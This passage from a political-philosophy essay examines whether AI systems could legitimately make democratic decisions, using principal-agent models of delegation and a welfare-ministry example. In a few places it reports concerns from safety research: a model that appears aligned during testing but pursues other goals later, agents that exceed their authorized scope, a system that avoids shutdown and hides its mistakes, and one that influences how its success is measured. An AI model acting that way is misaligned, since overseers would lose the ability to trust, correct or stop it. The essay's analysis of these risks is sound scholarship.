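Taken this far, the objection also threatens democracy, because voters may have hidden biases too. Estlund replies that equal voting is the default, since it doesn't formally set some citizens above others, and that only departures from it need extra justification. It is less clear how this applies to a system that replaces everybody's vote. All citizens are equally subject to its decisions, which seems to meet his standard, but whoever can retrain the system or rewrite the test has a power over the others that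 no ordinary voter has.

Estlund also has a more general worry about relying on a device for moral judgements. In his example, each card in a deck of 1,000 has a moral statement on it, and you know that 999 of the statements are true. You draw a card that says physician-assisted suicide is sometimes permissible. The statement is almost certainly true, yet he doubts that you have good reason to adopt it as your own view. He finds this puzzling, because he would expect people to defer to a physicist about physics. The example is a weaker objection to machine decisions than it first appears, because his theory doesn't require people to agree with the decisions they obey. A taxpayer who loses a vote can pay the tax and still think it unjust, and she could do the same if a machine had set the rate.

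A publicly checkable system could probably meet the requirement when it decides whether an income exceeds a limit. It would have much more trouble meeting it when deciding where the limit should be. A claim of 90% accuracy on that question would have to be checked against a list of right answers, and qualified people disagree about what belongs on it.

### Too strong or too vague

Some critics think the requirement is too strong because it lets false beliefs defeat good justifications, such as the fact that a system really does decide better. Estlund answers that people who care about truth should also want the truth about justification, which may be that some mistaken objections count. He concedes that this defends the coherence of his view but doesn't prove it. Under the philosopher Joseph Raz's rival test, an authority is normally justified if people act better on the reasons they already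 have by following it than by judging for themselves. By that test, a good record would count heavily in the system's favour whether or not everyone could accept it. The requirement is also harmful in emergencies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions climate change and pandemics as cases where the evidence for action may be strong while the democratic process fails to respond.

The complaint that the requirement is too vague seems more serious. Estlund gives no general account of who is qualified, and says he will draw the line on particular matters "as the argument requires." The result for AI systems depends on where that line is drawn. If a supporter and an opponent disagree about whether distrust of a well-tested system is paranoid or prudent, they can't use the theory to settle it.

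The requirement also applies to itself, so every qualified person has to accept it. Estlund guarantees this by treating anyone who rejects the correct version as unqualified. He points out that a sect could pass the same test if its members all agreed that only their own objections count. He concludes that the requirement has to be true as well as acceptable to the people it counts as qualified. That gives him a reason to reject the sect's version, but it doesn't help determine whether people who distrust the machine are qualified.

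A government may not need to settle this before it uses a system. Estlund allows that a law can be legitimate even though qualified people object to its content, because the procedure that produced it provides a separate justification. If parliament votes to let the system check incomes, supporters can defend the arrangement by pointing to the vote, without having to show that the system's accuracy is beyond reasonable doubt. They would have to show this if no one had voted for the system and they wanted it to decide simply because it is more accurate.

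## Majority authority when an AI system could settle the question

Waldron's case for majority rule depends partly on the lack of an agreed method for finding out who is right. If an AI system supplied such a method, this reasoning would seem to fail. Set out as an argument, the challenge runs:

1. A majority has authority over a question only because people disagree about the answer and have no agreed method for finding it.
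2. For some questions, an AI system could supply the method.
3. Where people have an agreed method, they should follow its answer rather than a vote.
4. On those questions, therefore, the majority has no authority.

Countries already settle some questions without a vote. Parliaments, for example, let a statistical office count how many people live in a town instead of voting on the number. The worry is that AI systems could lead countries to settle many more questions this way.

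The word "only" makes the first premise stronger than Waldron's view. He also thinks the right to vote entitles people to take part even when someone else would decide better, so an agreed method would remove only one of his reasons for majority rule. The second premise combines two claims, that the system is accurate and that people agree it is. How far either could be true depends on the kind of question.

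### Facts, values and mixtures

Suppose a parliament is considering whether to raise the hourly minimum wage from 12 to 15 euros. How many jobs employers would cut is a factual question. Whether one cleaner's lost job matters more than other cleaners' higher pay is a value question, which no observation could answer. Whether the minimum wage should be 15 euros is a mixed question, because it depends on both. Most questions that parliaments vote on are mixed. For example, members vote on whether to impose a tax, not on the factual question of whether it will raise revenue.

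Suppose a system correctly predicts, and everybody believes, that of one million workers who earn less than 15 euros, 960,000 will keep their jobs and gain 2,000 euros a year each, while 40,000 will lose their jobs and 20,000 euros a year each. Leaving aside employers and customers, the gains come to 1.92 billion euros and the losses to 0.8 billion. Someone who counts every euro equally will favour the increase, but someone who thinks a euro lost through unemployment should count three times will put the losses at 2.4 billion and oppose it. The losses outweigh the gains if a lost euro counts more than 2.4 times as much as a gained one, and the forecast is no reason to choose a weight above or below that.

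The challenge is still right when the facts are so one-sided that a good forecast ends a dispute that seemed to be about values. If only 4,000 workers would lose their jobs, for example, an opponent of the increase would have to count their losses about 25 times as heavily as the other workers' gains. Few people would do that, so people with very different values could agree on the increase.

### Why honest people go on disagreeing

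In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls listed reasons why sincere and intelligent people reach different conclusions even after full discussion. He called them the burdens of judgment. Better prediction would remove some of them and leave others as they are:

| Source of disagreement | In the minimum-wage dispute | Effect of better prediction |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence is complicated and conflicting | Studies of past increases point in different directions | Removes much of it |
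| People agree on what matters but weigh it differently | Higher pay against lost jobs | None |
| Concepts are vague | What counts as a decent wage | None |
| Experience shapes how people read evidence and weigh values | A café owner and a cleaner have lived through different troubles | Can correct their beliefs about facts, but not their weights |
| Different kinds of moral reasons support each side | Freedom of contract against fair pay | None |
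| No society has room for every value, so it must give some up | Better pay for people in work against first jobs for the young | May show that the sacrifice is smaller than people feared |

A supporter of the challenge could answer that many apparent disputes about values are really disputes about facts. People's views on the minimum wage, for example, tend to match their beliefs about whether it destroys jobs. If many disputes are like this, prediction might remove more disagreement than the table suggests. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that citizens often reason in ways that protect their political identities, and such people can also find reasons to distrust a forecast.

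### How well AI systems forecast in 2026

The factual part of the challenge has become much stronger since 2025. The forecasting platform Metaculus has repeatedly given the same questions about future events to AI systems and to a team of professional forecasters. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by an average of 0.26 points per question. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. The new gap is far from statistically significant (p = 0.935), but that doesn't prove the teams are equally good. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's analyses, gives margins of error of roughly nine to eleven points either way for the 2024 and 2025 rounds. If the latest round was about as imprecise, it could easily have missed a real difference of several points.

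Other contests have had similar results. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. In September, AI systems came first, second and fifth among hundreds of entrants in the Metaculus Cup, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

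Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) disputes the claim of parity. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the matter, but its criticisms are specific. ForecastBench compares current systems with forecasts that superforecasters made in 2024, mostly working alone, and some systems may be copying prediction market prices. The institute admits that the comparison becomes less reliable as the human forecasts age. This problem doesn't affect Wilson's result, because the professionals and the bots answered the same new questions. The Metaculus Cup is weaker evidence, since its human entrants aren't necessarily the best in the world and its questions look only about four months ahead.

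The forecasts are also cheap. One company charges a few dollars for a forecast and takes ten minutes, the Hindustan Times reports, whereas superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week. A parliament could afford to order one for every amendment. Governments have begun to buy them. The forecasting company Mantic, for example, has worked for the British government, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026).

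A legislator mainly needs to know what a law would cause, which is harder to predict than whether an event will happen. Parliaments may be more willing to raise the minimum wage when the economy is doing well. A system could correctly predict that employment will grow if parliament votes for 15 euros, even though the increase itself would eliminate jobs. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) explains this problem and reports that AI systems did significantly worse on questions of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?" when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Researchers at the institute expect gradual improvement. They are now testing causal forecasts in Freeciv, a computer strategy game, because they can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what follows. No one can build the same kind of track record for forecasts about laws,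 because a national economy can't be replayed.

Greater capability may not help with every kind of question. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) tested language models on quantities whose growth accelerates and may suddenly change course, as in epidemics and financial bubbles. The more capable models gave worse forecasts of the range of possible outcomes. Voters would especially want a reliable answer in an epidemic, because waiting for the facts to become clear leads to more deaths.

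The evidence therefore supports trusting the best AI systems about as much as we trust professional forecasters on short-term events whose outcomes can be checked later. It doesn't show that these systems can settle what a law would do over ten years.

### Choosing the system

Even if these gaps closed, people would still have to choose among systems that differ. In Wilson's comparison, the ten best bots nearly matched the professionals, but a team of all 274 bots trailed by about 12 points. People can at least compare track records for forecasts, but not for value questions, because no later event shows that a lost job should have counted 2.4 times.

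On such questions, the choice of model can affect the answer, as it did in Engel's trolley experiment. *Testing Cross-Model Consistency in Economic and Policy Predictions*, an informal test of older models by the head of the nonprofit PolicyEngine, asked for economic forecasts that depended on who won an election. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini predicted differences in the same direction, while Claude and Gemini refused to make politically oriented predictions. Agreement on direction between two models from one company is very weak evidence of a settled answer. Neither test asked models to choose a policy, so the tests don't show how much current systems would disagree about the minimum wage.

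The instructions matter as much as the model. Someone has to decide whether the system should maximize total pay, protect the poorest workers or keep unemployment below some limit, and people who disagree about the minimum wage will disagree about that too. Supporters of the challenge can reply that one argument about instructions is better than a thousand about policies. That may be true, and it is a good reason for a parliament to consider adopting a system. But people would still need a fair way to settle the argument about instructions, and Waldron's reasons for majority voting apply to it, so the majority would keep its authority and use it to decide a more general question.

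The idea of an agreed method also has a problem. If nearly everyone accepted the system's answer, a majority would vote for it, and taking the question away from voters would change nothing. The answer and the vote conflict only when a majority rejects the answer, and then the method is no longer agreed unless supporters can show that the people who reject it are being unreasonable. They might be able to show this for a well-tested revenue estimate, but for the weight given to lost jobs, they would have to meet Estlund's requirement that every qualified point of view can accept the justification.

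### A right answer and a right to impose it

Proving an answer correct does not give anyone the right to enforce it. Estlund asks what makes an expert the boss, and the same question applies to an AI system and to whoever operates it.

Slater (2025), in *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, takes this challenge further by granting almost all of its assumptions. He imagines an AI system called Landru, which uses data about the whole population to design policies that people generally consider far better than their politicians' own. Politicians start adopting its proposals. Much later, one of them departs from its advice, with bad results, and the public votes in a referendum to let Landru make all policy from then on. Landru responds to changes of opinion between elections and can give everyone's views equal weight.

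Slater uses the example against a defence of lottocracy, the philosopher Alexander Guerrero's proposal to replace elected parliaments with legislatures that each handle one subject. A lottery would pick about 300 members for each legislature, to serve three-year terms. Guerrero argues that they would govern better and follow public opinion more closely than politicians do, partly because rich interests would gain little from buying a member whose role is so small and brief. Slater points out that if good policy and responsiveness were all that mattered, the same argument would favour Landru over the lottery.

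Slater thinks both arrangements lack authorization. If an assistant orders new furniture without asking, the employer can feel wronged even if she would have ordered the same furniture herself. Slater explains this using the philosopher Ben Colburn's account of autonomy, on which people are autonomous when they decide for themselves what is valuable and live by it through decisions that make them responsible for how their lives go. He applies the same idea to a society. If its laws merely match what its members would have chosen, they haven't made those laws their own.

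On this account, autonomy concerns a whole life, or a society's whole history, so the public must have a regular say, not just a single vote. It must also know something about the policies and the reasons for them, because people can't be responsible for decisions that are a complete mystery to them. Only some people need to understand the explanation, as long as they can pass it on. A system whose reasoning nobody can follow doesn't meet this requirement, however good its policies are. The account still allows a lot of delegation. A society must make enough important decisions itself, but it could presumably leave revenue estimates to a system and remain autonomous.

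The argument is weaker against a system that voters have approved. In a second version of Slater's example, the employer has told her assistant to decide a wide range of matters. Slater admits that the assistant then does her no wrong, and says only that she may feel something is missing from her involvement. The people who voted for Landru are in much the same position. They may have lost something valuable, but it doesn't follow that Landru's laws lack authority. Slater also declines to say how often people must vote, and he assumes without much argument that what makes one person autonomous carries over to a nation. A citizen who voted against a law may not see herself as its author. Waldron and Christiano can explain more directly why a grant of power loses its force when later voters can't end it, since those voters never had an equal say.

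### Predicted wishes in place of votes

A bolder proposal would also drop the referendum and have the government act directly on what everybody wants, if a system can infer it. In Isaac Asimov's story *Franchise* (1955), the computer Multivac interviews one citizen and then decides who will run the country.

Some existing tools do a small part of this. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) describes Remesh, a platform the United Nations uses in peacebuilding. Participants write opinions and vote on some of those written by others, and the software estimates the votes they didn't cast, with a reported accuracy of 75 to 80%. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine uses language models to draft statements of common ground and predict how much each participant will like them, but its developers tested it on groups of about five people.

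An AI system that predicts individual votes with about 80% accuracy can still get the majority wrong. Suppose 540 of 1,000 voters want a higher minimum wage and 460 don't. The system correctly identifies 75% of the supporters and 90% of the opponents, perhaps because supporters write less about politics. It is right about 82% of the voters, but it counts only 451 in favour and wrongly predicts that the proposal will fail. If it were equally accurate for both groups, its errors would shrink the majority without reversing it. The direction of the errors therefore matters as much as their number, and citizens could hardly check that direction without holding the vote.

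Better data would fix this problem, but Revel and Pénigaud argue that there would still be no single collective will for a system to discover, because fair ways of combining the same wishes give different results. In one of their examples, adapted here to the minimum wage, four of seven voters rank 15 euros first, 13 second and 12 last. Two prefer 13, then 12, then 15, and one prefers 12, then 13, then 15. If only first choices count, 15 euros wins with four votes. If a first place earns two points and a second place one, 13 euros wins by nine points to eight. A system that knows every ranking still needs a rule for combining them, and people have to choose that rule.

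Revel and Pénigaud also object to letting such a system take binding decisions for several other reasons. Everybody can see how "one person, one vote" treats people equally, but few could tell whether a language model gave their words equal weight. A model also can't answer for its conclusions as an official can. And if people come to regard it as far wiser than they are, nobody will feel qualified to contradict it. Better explanations and a court of appeal might meet some of these objections, but they would not remove another danger described in the paper. A ruler who claims to embody exactly what the people want can dismiss opponents in the name of a will they supposedly share. Elected representatives visibly fall short of the people's wishes, which gives citizens room to object.

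Another, simpler objection is that predicting someone would grant a power is not the same as their granting it. A bank may know with near certainty that a customer would accept a loan, but it can't charge her interest until she does. Likewise, voting changes who holds power as well as revealing what people want. Revel and Pénigaud conclude that inferred wishes should help citizens understand one another but shouldn't bind them. A parliament could use a summary of these wishes as it uses an opinion poll.

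*One Person, One Bot* (Lavi, 2025) tries to keep the grant. Each citizen would have an AI agent that votes on every bill according to her views, and she could decide how much freedom to give it and when to step in. This comes closer to authorization than Multivac does, because each citizen has her own delegate and can overrule it. But if a citizen never looks at her agent's votes, this is hard to distinguish from inference. Lavi worries that somebody could manipulate millions of agents through the news they read, and that the leaders who would have to build the system would lose power by it. Lavi's suggestion that people may no longer need secret ballots once power is widely shared is less convincing, because an employer or a violent spouse could still punish someone for the views stored in her agent.

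### Whether people would accept it

In *Artificial Intelligence for Political Decision-Making in the European Union* (2020), Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich ran an online experiment with 572 participants to compare how people view decisions made by EU politicians alone, by an AI system alone, and by the two together. Participants thought politicians alone gave citizens the best opportunity to take part. They rated the mixed arrangement about as highly as politicians alone for its process and results, but tended to regard an AI system deciding alone as illegitimate. The experiment predates today's language models, and participants were judging descriptions of systems they had never lived under, so attitudes may since have moved in either direction.

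Public attitudes toward decisions made by AI systems could become much more favourable without authorizing anything. Tenants may pay rent for years to a man they believe owns their building, but their acceptance doesn't make him the owner. Similarly, a survey in which 80% of people say they would accept a minimum wage set by an AI system gives no one the power to set it. The respondents have not agreed on the system's instructions, its limits or a way to end the arrangement. A parliament could reasonably treat such a survey as a reason to vote on a proposal that specifies those terms.

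## The chain of delegation as a series of principals and agents

A parliament that voted for such terms would still have to make sure the system kept to them. Parliaments have the same problem with ministers, and ministers with their officials. Political scientists study this problem with a theory from economics, in which a principal delegates a task to an agent. They take the principal's wishes as given and study how closely the agent will follow them.

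### Strøm's chain

The political scientist Kaare Strøm applied this theory to parliaments in a 2000 essay, *Delegation and Accountability in Parliamentary Democracies*, and he and his co-editors gave the later study of 17 countries the same title. By his minimal definition, a country is a parliamentary democracy if a majority in parliament can remove the cabinet. His fuller definition describes an ideal type in which power passes down a single line, and at each link a principal lets an agent act in its place, on conditions. In a presidential system, by contrast, voters elect a president and a legislature separately, and officials may have to satisfy both.

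A single line of delegation makes it easy to see who answers to whom. Strøm also credits parliamentary government with quick decisions, but he thinks it is often poor at holding people to account and lets outsiders see too little of how it works.

Agency drift, the gap between what the principal wanted and what the agent does, has two main sources. One is that the principal can't tell what kind of agent she is choosing, which economists call hidden information or adverse selection. For example, someone who believes most tenants cheat may be especially keen to work as a fraud investigator. The other is that the principal can't see what the agent does once he has the job, which is called hidden action or moral hazard. For example, a caseworker may close difficult files unread so he can go home early.

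Before they delegate, principals can select agents carefully and design the contract, which covers the agent's powers, limits and rewards. Afterwards they can monitor the agent and rely on checks by others, such as courts and auditors that can block or reverse what the agent does. Strøm thinks parliamentary government deals better with hidden information than with hidden action. A future minister usually spends years in a party and in parliament, where colleagues find out what she is like. Once she is in office, the same colleagues have little to gain from exposing her mistakes. He warned that this screening was getting worse.

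### Patrols and alarms

Monitoring takes time that legislators would rather spend on something else. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways for the American Congress to do it. In a "police patrol," Congress looks for trouble itself by reading documents, commissioning studies and holding hearings. With a "fire alarm," it relies on citizens and interest groups to look for trouble, gives them access to information and the right to challenge decisions in court, and waits for complaints.

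*The Bureaucracy*, a set of lecture slides by Magazinnik, lays out the argument that members of Congress prefer alarms to patrols. Members want to be re-elected, so they seek credit and avoid blame. A patrol uses up their time on offices where nothing is wrong, while an alarm brings them the problems their voters care about, and other people do the searching. A Congress that seems to neglect its agencies may therefore control them well.

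*Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) describes scholars who disagree because they expect officials to use their expertise to mislead legislators, so that delegating amounts to abdicating. Another objection, which Magazinnik takes from the political scientist Rachel Potter, is that agencies often act first. The Affordable Care Act ran to more than 2,400 pages without settling whether American women would pay for contraception, and the health department settled it by a rule. Congress can learn from an alarm that people dislike such a rule, but not that the rule departs from what Congress wanted if Congress never decided what it wanted.

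### When delegation pays

The textbook chapter *Delegation* (2013) describes the basic trade-off in which an agency knows more than the legislature but may want something different. *The Ally Principle and Bureaucratic Structure* (Jo, 2010) sets out the standard model, in which the outcome depends on the policy and a random shock. The agent sees the shock before choosing a policy, while the principal knows only how likely each shock is.

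Suppose the welfare minister wants housing payments to cover half of the average tenant's rent. She has to set the payments before she knows what rents will do. If she leaves them alone, they may end up covering anything from 40% to 60%, with every value equally likely. Count ten percentage points as one unit and measure from her target:

outcome = policy + shock, where the shock is uniform between −1 and 1.

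The minister wants an outcome of 0, and her loss is the square of the outcome, so a miss twice as big is four times as bad. If she decides alone, without knowing the shock, her best policy is 0. The outcome then equals the shock, which is drawn evenly from −1 to 1, so her average loss is 1/3, or about 0.333.

An AI system with live rent data detects the shock and can achieve any outcome it targets. If it targets *b* instead of 0, the outcome is always *b* and her loss is *b*². She is better off delegating if *b*² is less than 1/3, which means a bias of less than 0.577 in either direction. A system that always covers 55% of rent gives her a loss of 0.25, so she should use it. One that always covers 56% gives her a loss of 0.36, so she should leave the payments alone.

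Among equally well-informed agents, the principal should pick the least biased, a rule political scientists call the ally principle. Bendor and Meirowitz (2004), in *Spatial Models of Delegation*, warn that researchers have relied on a narrow set of assumptions and have not understood how much depends on them. According to Jo, their own analysis shows that the principle can fail if agents differ in ability or don't know everything about the shock.

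One assumption matters a great deal for AI. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, point out that the classic models let the principal know the agent's bias, which they consider unrealistic for AI systems. A known bias is often easy to deal with. If the system always overshoots by six points, the minister can ask for 44% and get 50%. (An official might notice the trick and adjust, but a simple program won't.)

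She has no such remedy if she doesn't know the bias. Suppose she estimates that it averages 0, with a standard deviation of 0.6. Her expected loss is the square of the average bias plus the variance, or 0 + 0.36 = 0.36. Delegation fails even though the average bias she expects is 0.

Limits on what the system may do can make it well worth using even if the minister could not trust it with a free hand. Suppose the bias is either +0.6 or −0.6, with equal probability, which gives the same average and standard deviation as before. The minister now forbids any policy below −0.4 or above 0.4, so the system can't move the payments by more than four points of rent. If its bias is +0.6, it still reaches its preferred outcome for 40% of the possible shocks, and her loss in each of those cases is 0.36. For the other 60%, it runs into the limit. The outcome is then equally likely to fall anywhere between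 −0.6 and 0.6, with an average loss of 0.12. Her overall average loss is 0.4 × 0.36 + 0.6 × 0.12 = 0.216, and it is the same if the bias is −0.6.

Herrmann and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in a much more general model. To hand over every possible decision, a principal has to be almost sure that the agent shares her values, and also has to defer to its beliefs. Handing over only one kind of decision requires less than this. In their example, a badly underconfident forecaster puts the chance of rain at 60% whenever it is going to rain and at 40% whenever it isn't. A principal who thinks rain is as likely as not never does worse by letting him accept or refuse her bets on rain. But she would disagree with some of his choices if she heard his forecast. If he said 60%, she would gladly pay 90 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains, and he would refuse.

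Most models of delegation leave out the fact that a more capable agent also faces different decisions. No caseworker ever had to decide what to do about an odd transfer in one of 300,000 bank accounts, because no caseworker could look at them all. An AI system that handles familiar claims better than people do may still make the minister worse off if it creates new decisions that it handles badly.

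### Longer and shorter chains

Each link in the chain can add drift. Suppose that every agent misses its principal's aim by a random amount with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.3, and that the misses are independent, so their variances add up. Over three links the expected loss is 3 × 0.09 = 0.27, which is still better than the 0.333 that parliament would lose by deciding in ignorance. Over four links it is 0.36, so parliament would do better to decide for itself.

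It helps if agents drift independently, because some of their misses cancel out. If every agent drifts by 0.3 in the same direction, two links are enough to produce a miss of 0.6 and a loss of 0.36. This could easily happen in a ministry where everyone is under pressure to save money.

AI systems can shorten the chain. If parliament's wishes pass through a minister, a department head and a regional manager to a caseworker, there are four links. If the department head instead instructs a system that decides the claims, there are three, and on these numbers delegation is worthwhile again. This holds only if the supplier's engineers don't add a link of their own, as they did in the stopped-payment example. The calculation also leaves out how errors add up across cases. A thousand caseworkers drift in different directions, so their errors partly cancel across the country, though not for the individual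 tenant. That cancelling is lost with a single system, which drifts the same way for everybody.

Parliament can get better decisions from an AI system when the person overseeing the system disagrees with parliament more. Jo replaces the single agent with a subordinate who makes a first choice and a boss who can change it with some time and effort. Suppose parliament wants 0, the subordinate wants 0.5, and the boss counts the time and effort of changing a decision as a loss of 0.25. A boss who wants 0.1 is close to parliament, but she leaves a choice of 0.5 in place because changing it to 0.1 would gain her only 0.16, the square of the distance. A boss who wants −0.2 would overrule a choice of 0.5. The subordinate knows this and chooses 0.3, which is just close enough for her to accept and closer to what parliament wants.

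If the subordinate is a program that isn't designed to account for its boss's response, it proposes 0.5. The first boss still accepts this, and the second changes the outcome to −0.2, which is even better for parliament. An ally in charge is therefore of little use to parliament if correcting the system is too much trouble for her.

### The controls applied to an AI agent

**Selection** probably improves the most. A ministry can test a system on thousands of old claims, which it could never ask of an applicant for a caseworker's job. It can also rerun the claims with different names or nationalities to see whether the answers change. In the model, testing reduces the minister's uncertainty about the bias. If the standard deviation falls from 0.6 to 0.3 and she corrects for any average error, her expected loss falls from 0.36 to 0.09.

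However, the tests are informative only if the system behaves the same way in use. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) mentions a worry from safety research that a model might appear to share its developers' aims during evaluation and pursue other goals later. The seller may also know about weaknesses that the ministry's tests missed, in which case the supplier, rather than the applicant, holds the hidden information.

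An AI system removes an old difficulty in contract design. Magazinnik describes a model by the political scientists Sean Gailmard and John Patty, in which the government can't match private salaries, so it has to reward expertise with discretion. Officials who care little about policy don't become experts, while those who do have strong views and use their discretion to act on them. Gailmard and Patty conclude that there is no such thing as neutral competence. A ministry doesn't have to give an AI system discretion in return for learning the housing rules, so it can have expertise and tight limits at once. The system may still have leanings from its training, but the ministry didn't have to accept them to get the expertise.

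Written limits on a system aren't enough, though. *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft by Bucci and Lu for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, separates what a system can do from what it has a right to do. A caseworker with a key to the archive knows that the key doesn't entitle her to read her neighbour's file. For a system, they argue, access controls have to enforce that distinction, and these lose detail. The Housing Support Act allows suspension on "reasonable grounds," but the system's login may record only that it can suspend payments. Bucci and Lu recommend giving a system the least authority it needs and blocking any action whose authorization the software can't confirm. Their claim that automated systems can't seek clarification as people do seems too strong for language models, which can ask questions. Relying on them to ask is still risky,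 because in 2026 developers reported that some AI agents had exceeded their authorized scope.

**Monitoring** through patrols becomes easier because a ministry can log every step a system takes and search the whole log, whereas nobody records what a caseworker was thinking. Patrols that were once too expensive become routine. Alarms may work less well because they depend on people noticing that something is wrong, and a tenant who gets a standard letter with no reasons may assume that the ministry is right.

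Suppose the system suspends 40,000 payments and 5% of the suspensions are mistakes. If one in ten of the wrongly suspended tenants complains, the ministry hears from 200 of them and never learns of the other 1,800. Those who complain are likely to be the ones with time, good language skills or a lawyer. If auditors examine 400 suspensions at random, they will find about 20 mistakes, enough to estimate that between 3% and 7% of all suspensions are wrong. Their sample will also include people who would never have complained. The ministry needs both complaints and audits, because an audit of 400 files would leave most of the 2,000 mistakes uncorrected.

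Checks by others work as long as the others can reach their own view. A tribunal can compare a claimant's payslips with the legal limit without knowing how the AI system works. A second AI system can examine far more claims than a tribunal, but if it comes from the same supplier or learned from the same records, it may repeat the first system's mistakes and so give the ministry no independent opinion.

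### Why dismissal does not deter a system

The threat of losing a job deters carelessness because people think ahead. Suppose that closing files unread saves a caseworker effort that he values at 500 euros, that his job is worth 30,000 euros to him, and that his manager has a one-in-twenty chance of catching him. His expected loss is 1,500 euros, so he reads the files. A system that places no value on its position has an expected loss of zero, even if the ministry is certain to catch every error. Monitoring a person can therefore prevent mistakes that nobody checks for, while monitoring such a system helps only if someone uses the findings to repair it.

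The difference from real civil services is smaller than this suggests. As Jo notes, merit rules protect officials from arbitrary dismissal, and most departments lack good ways to reward or punish them. Developers can also penalize errors during training, which may greatly change a system's later behaviour, but this is closer to redesigning an agent than to deterring one. Deterrence might even backfire. Some safety researchers expect a very capable system pursuing a goal to try to avoid being shut down, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. The threat of replacement would then give it a reason to hide its mistakes.

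A ministry can return every office to last month's version of an AI system in one afternoon, while retraining a thousand caseworkers takes months. To do this, it needs a working alternative to go back to, and the withdrawal has to reach every part of the system. Bucci and Lu point out that a principal may revoke a power while an agent is using it, so somebody has to decide beforehand whether actions in progress should finish. Even an immediate shutdown doesn't recall a letter that the agent has already sent to a tenant's landlord.

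People can still lose their jobs over an AI system, and a minister who fears this may test it more carefully. Her incentives may differ from the supplier's, which raises the question of whose agent the system is.

### When the agent far outstrips the principal

All of this assumes that the principal can judge how the agent is doing. Rost imagines a case where she can't, in which a superintelligent system has a legally limited task, such as checking whether countries are keeping a treaty. He compares the system with a central bank.

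Central bankers know more about money than legislators do, but legislators have three ways to hold them to account. The bank publishes its minutes, its governor testifies in parliament, and politicians choose the next governor. These checks can make up for one another's weaknesses. If the minutes are obscure, a committee whose staff includes economists can still ask why inflation is twice the target, and politicians can appoint a different governor if the answers are poor.

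Rost argues that the checks would fail together if the agent were far more capable than its overseers, because all of them depend on the overseers' ability to evaluate it for themselves. The overseers couldn't follow its reasoning or judge its testimony. They might see that things had gone badly but be unable to tell whether the system had caused it. Replacing the governor also has no real equivalent when the agent isn't a person. A very capable system might foresee how people would measure its success and influence the measurements.

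This argument is about a hypothetical system and is not based on an experiment. It seems to go too far in treating sanctions as dependent on understanding. Voters throw out governments after a recession without knowing much economics. A parliament could likewise withdraw a system's powers because the results were bad, or merely because its members felt uneasy, as long as the system couldn't stop it. Rost himself calls sanctions the most tractable part of accountability and says the difficulty is ensuring that the system can't block them.

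Rost's argument is much more convincing for treaties than for housing claims. A tribunal can check in an hour whether a tenant's income was below the limit, however sophisticated the system that ruled otherwise, but nobody can check so easily whether a treaty held because of the system's advice. In the model's terms, the principal in the treaty case never learns the agent's bias, so she can't correct for it and has to rely on limits. Rost thinks institutions could be designed to keep such a system within a limited scope, but he expects constant pressure to widen it, because the system would be better than any human institution at the next task.

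### What the model leaves out

In the model, the principal is whoever gives the orders. A dictator choosing a police chief could use the same formula as a parliament choosing a regulator. The formula shows when delegation serves the principal, but not whether she had the power to delegate.

Suppose the Housing Support Act says that only parliament may set the level of payments, and a civil servant lets an AI system set it anyway. The system has a bias of 0.1, so the loss is only 0.01 and everybody from parliament down is better off, but nobody with the right to hand over that power has done so. Conversely, parliament might pass a valid law that gives the power to a system with a bias of 0.8. That system would be authorized, even though the loss would be 0.64, almost twice the loss from ignorance.

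In *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, Mateescu proposes five conditions for legitimate delegation: the user has authorized the delegation and can withdraw it, its scope is limited, she can follow what the system did, she can contest it, and she keeps the skills she needs to supervise the system. He says authorization can't come from default settings or from agreeing to a platform's general terms. Most of his examples involve people delegating their own affairs, such as booking a trip. A minister, however, delegates power that belongs to others, so her consent isn't enough unless somebody gave her the right to pass that power on.

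*Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* includes "accountable and traceable authority" among its principles. According to Bucci and Lu, an investigator should be able to reconstruct, after any action, the series of grants that leads from the system back to whoever first held the authority. For the tenant whose payment stopped, the investigator would start from the log entry and look for the system's permission to suspend payments, the civil servant who approved that permission, the minister's order that let him approve it, and the section of the Act behind the order. An ordinary log usually covers only the first of these, because engineers keep it to find faults. A fuller record would let the investigator see where the chain breaks, but it couldn't supply the missing authority, since proof that a civil servant signed the approval doesn't show that the Act allowed him to sign it.

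## Whose agent the system is: government, legislature, supplier or voters

In the delegation model, each agent has one principal, but real officials have several. A caseworker in the welfare ministry takes orders from her minister but must also follow the Housing Support Act, respect the tribunal's rulings and answer parliament truthfully. These duties usually agree, but they would conflict if, a month before an election, the minister ordered the ministry to suspend payments in every district that voted for the opposition.

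The minister is the nearest principal, so an AI system that simply does what its user wants would suspend all those payments overnight. In the principal-agent model, that would count as no drift from what the minister wanted. But parliament let the ministry suspend payments only on reasonable grounds, and living in an opposition district isn't one. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) cites Alexander Hamilton's argument that an act under delegated power is void if it violates the terms of the delegation. Voters delegate power to the caseworker through the Act as well as through the minister, and the minister can't pass on a power that the Act withholds.

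### Officials who refuse, delay, resign or report

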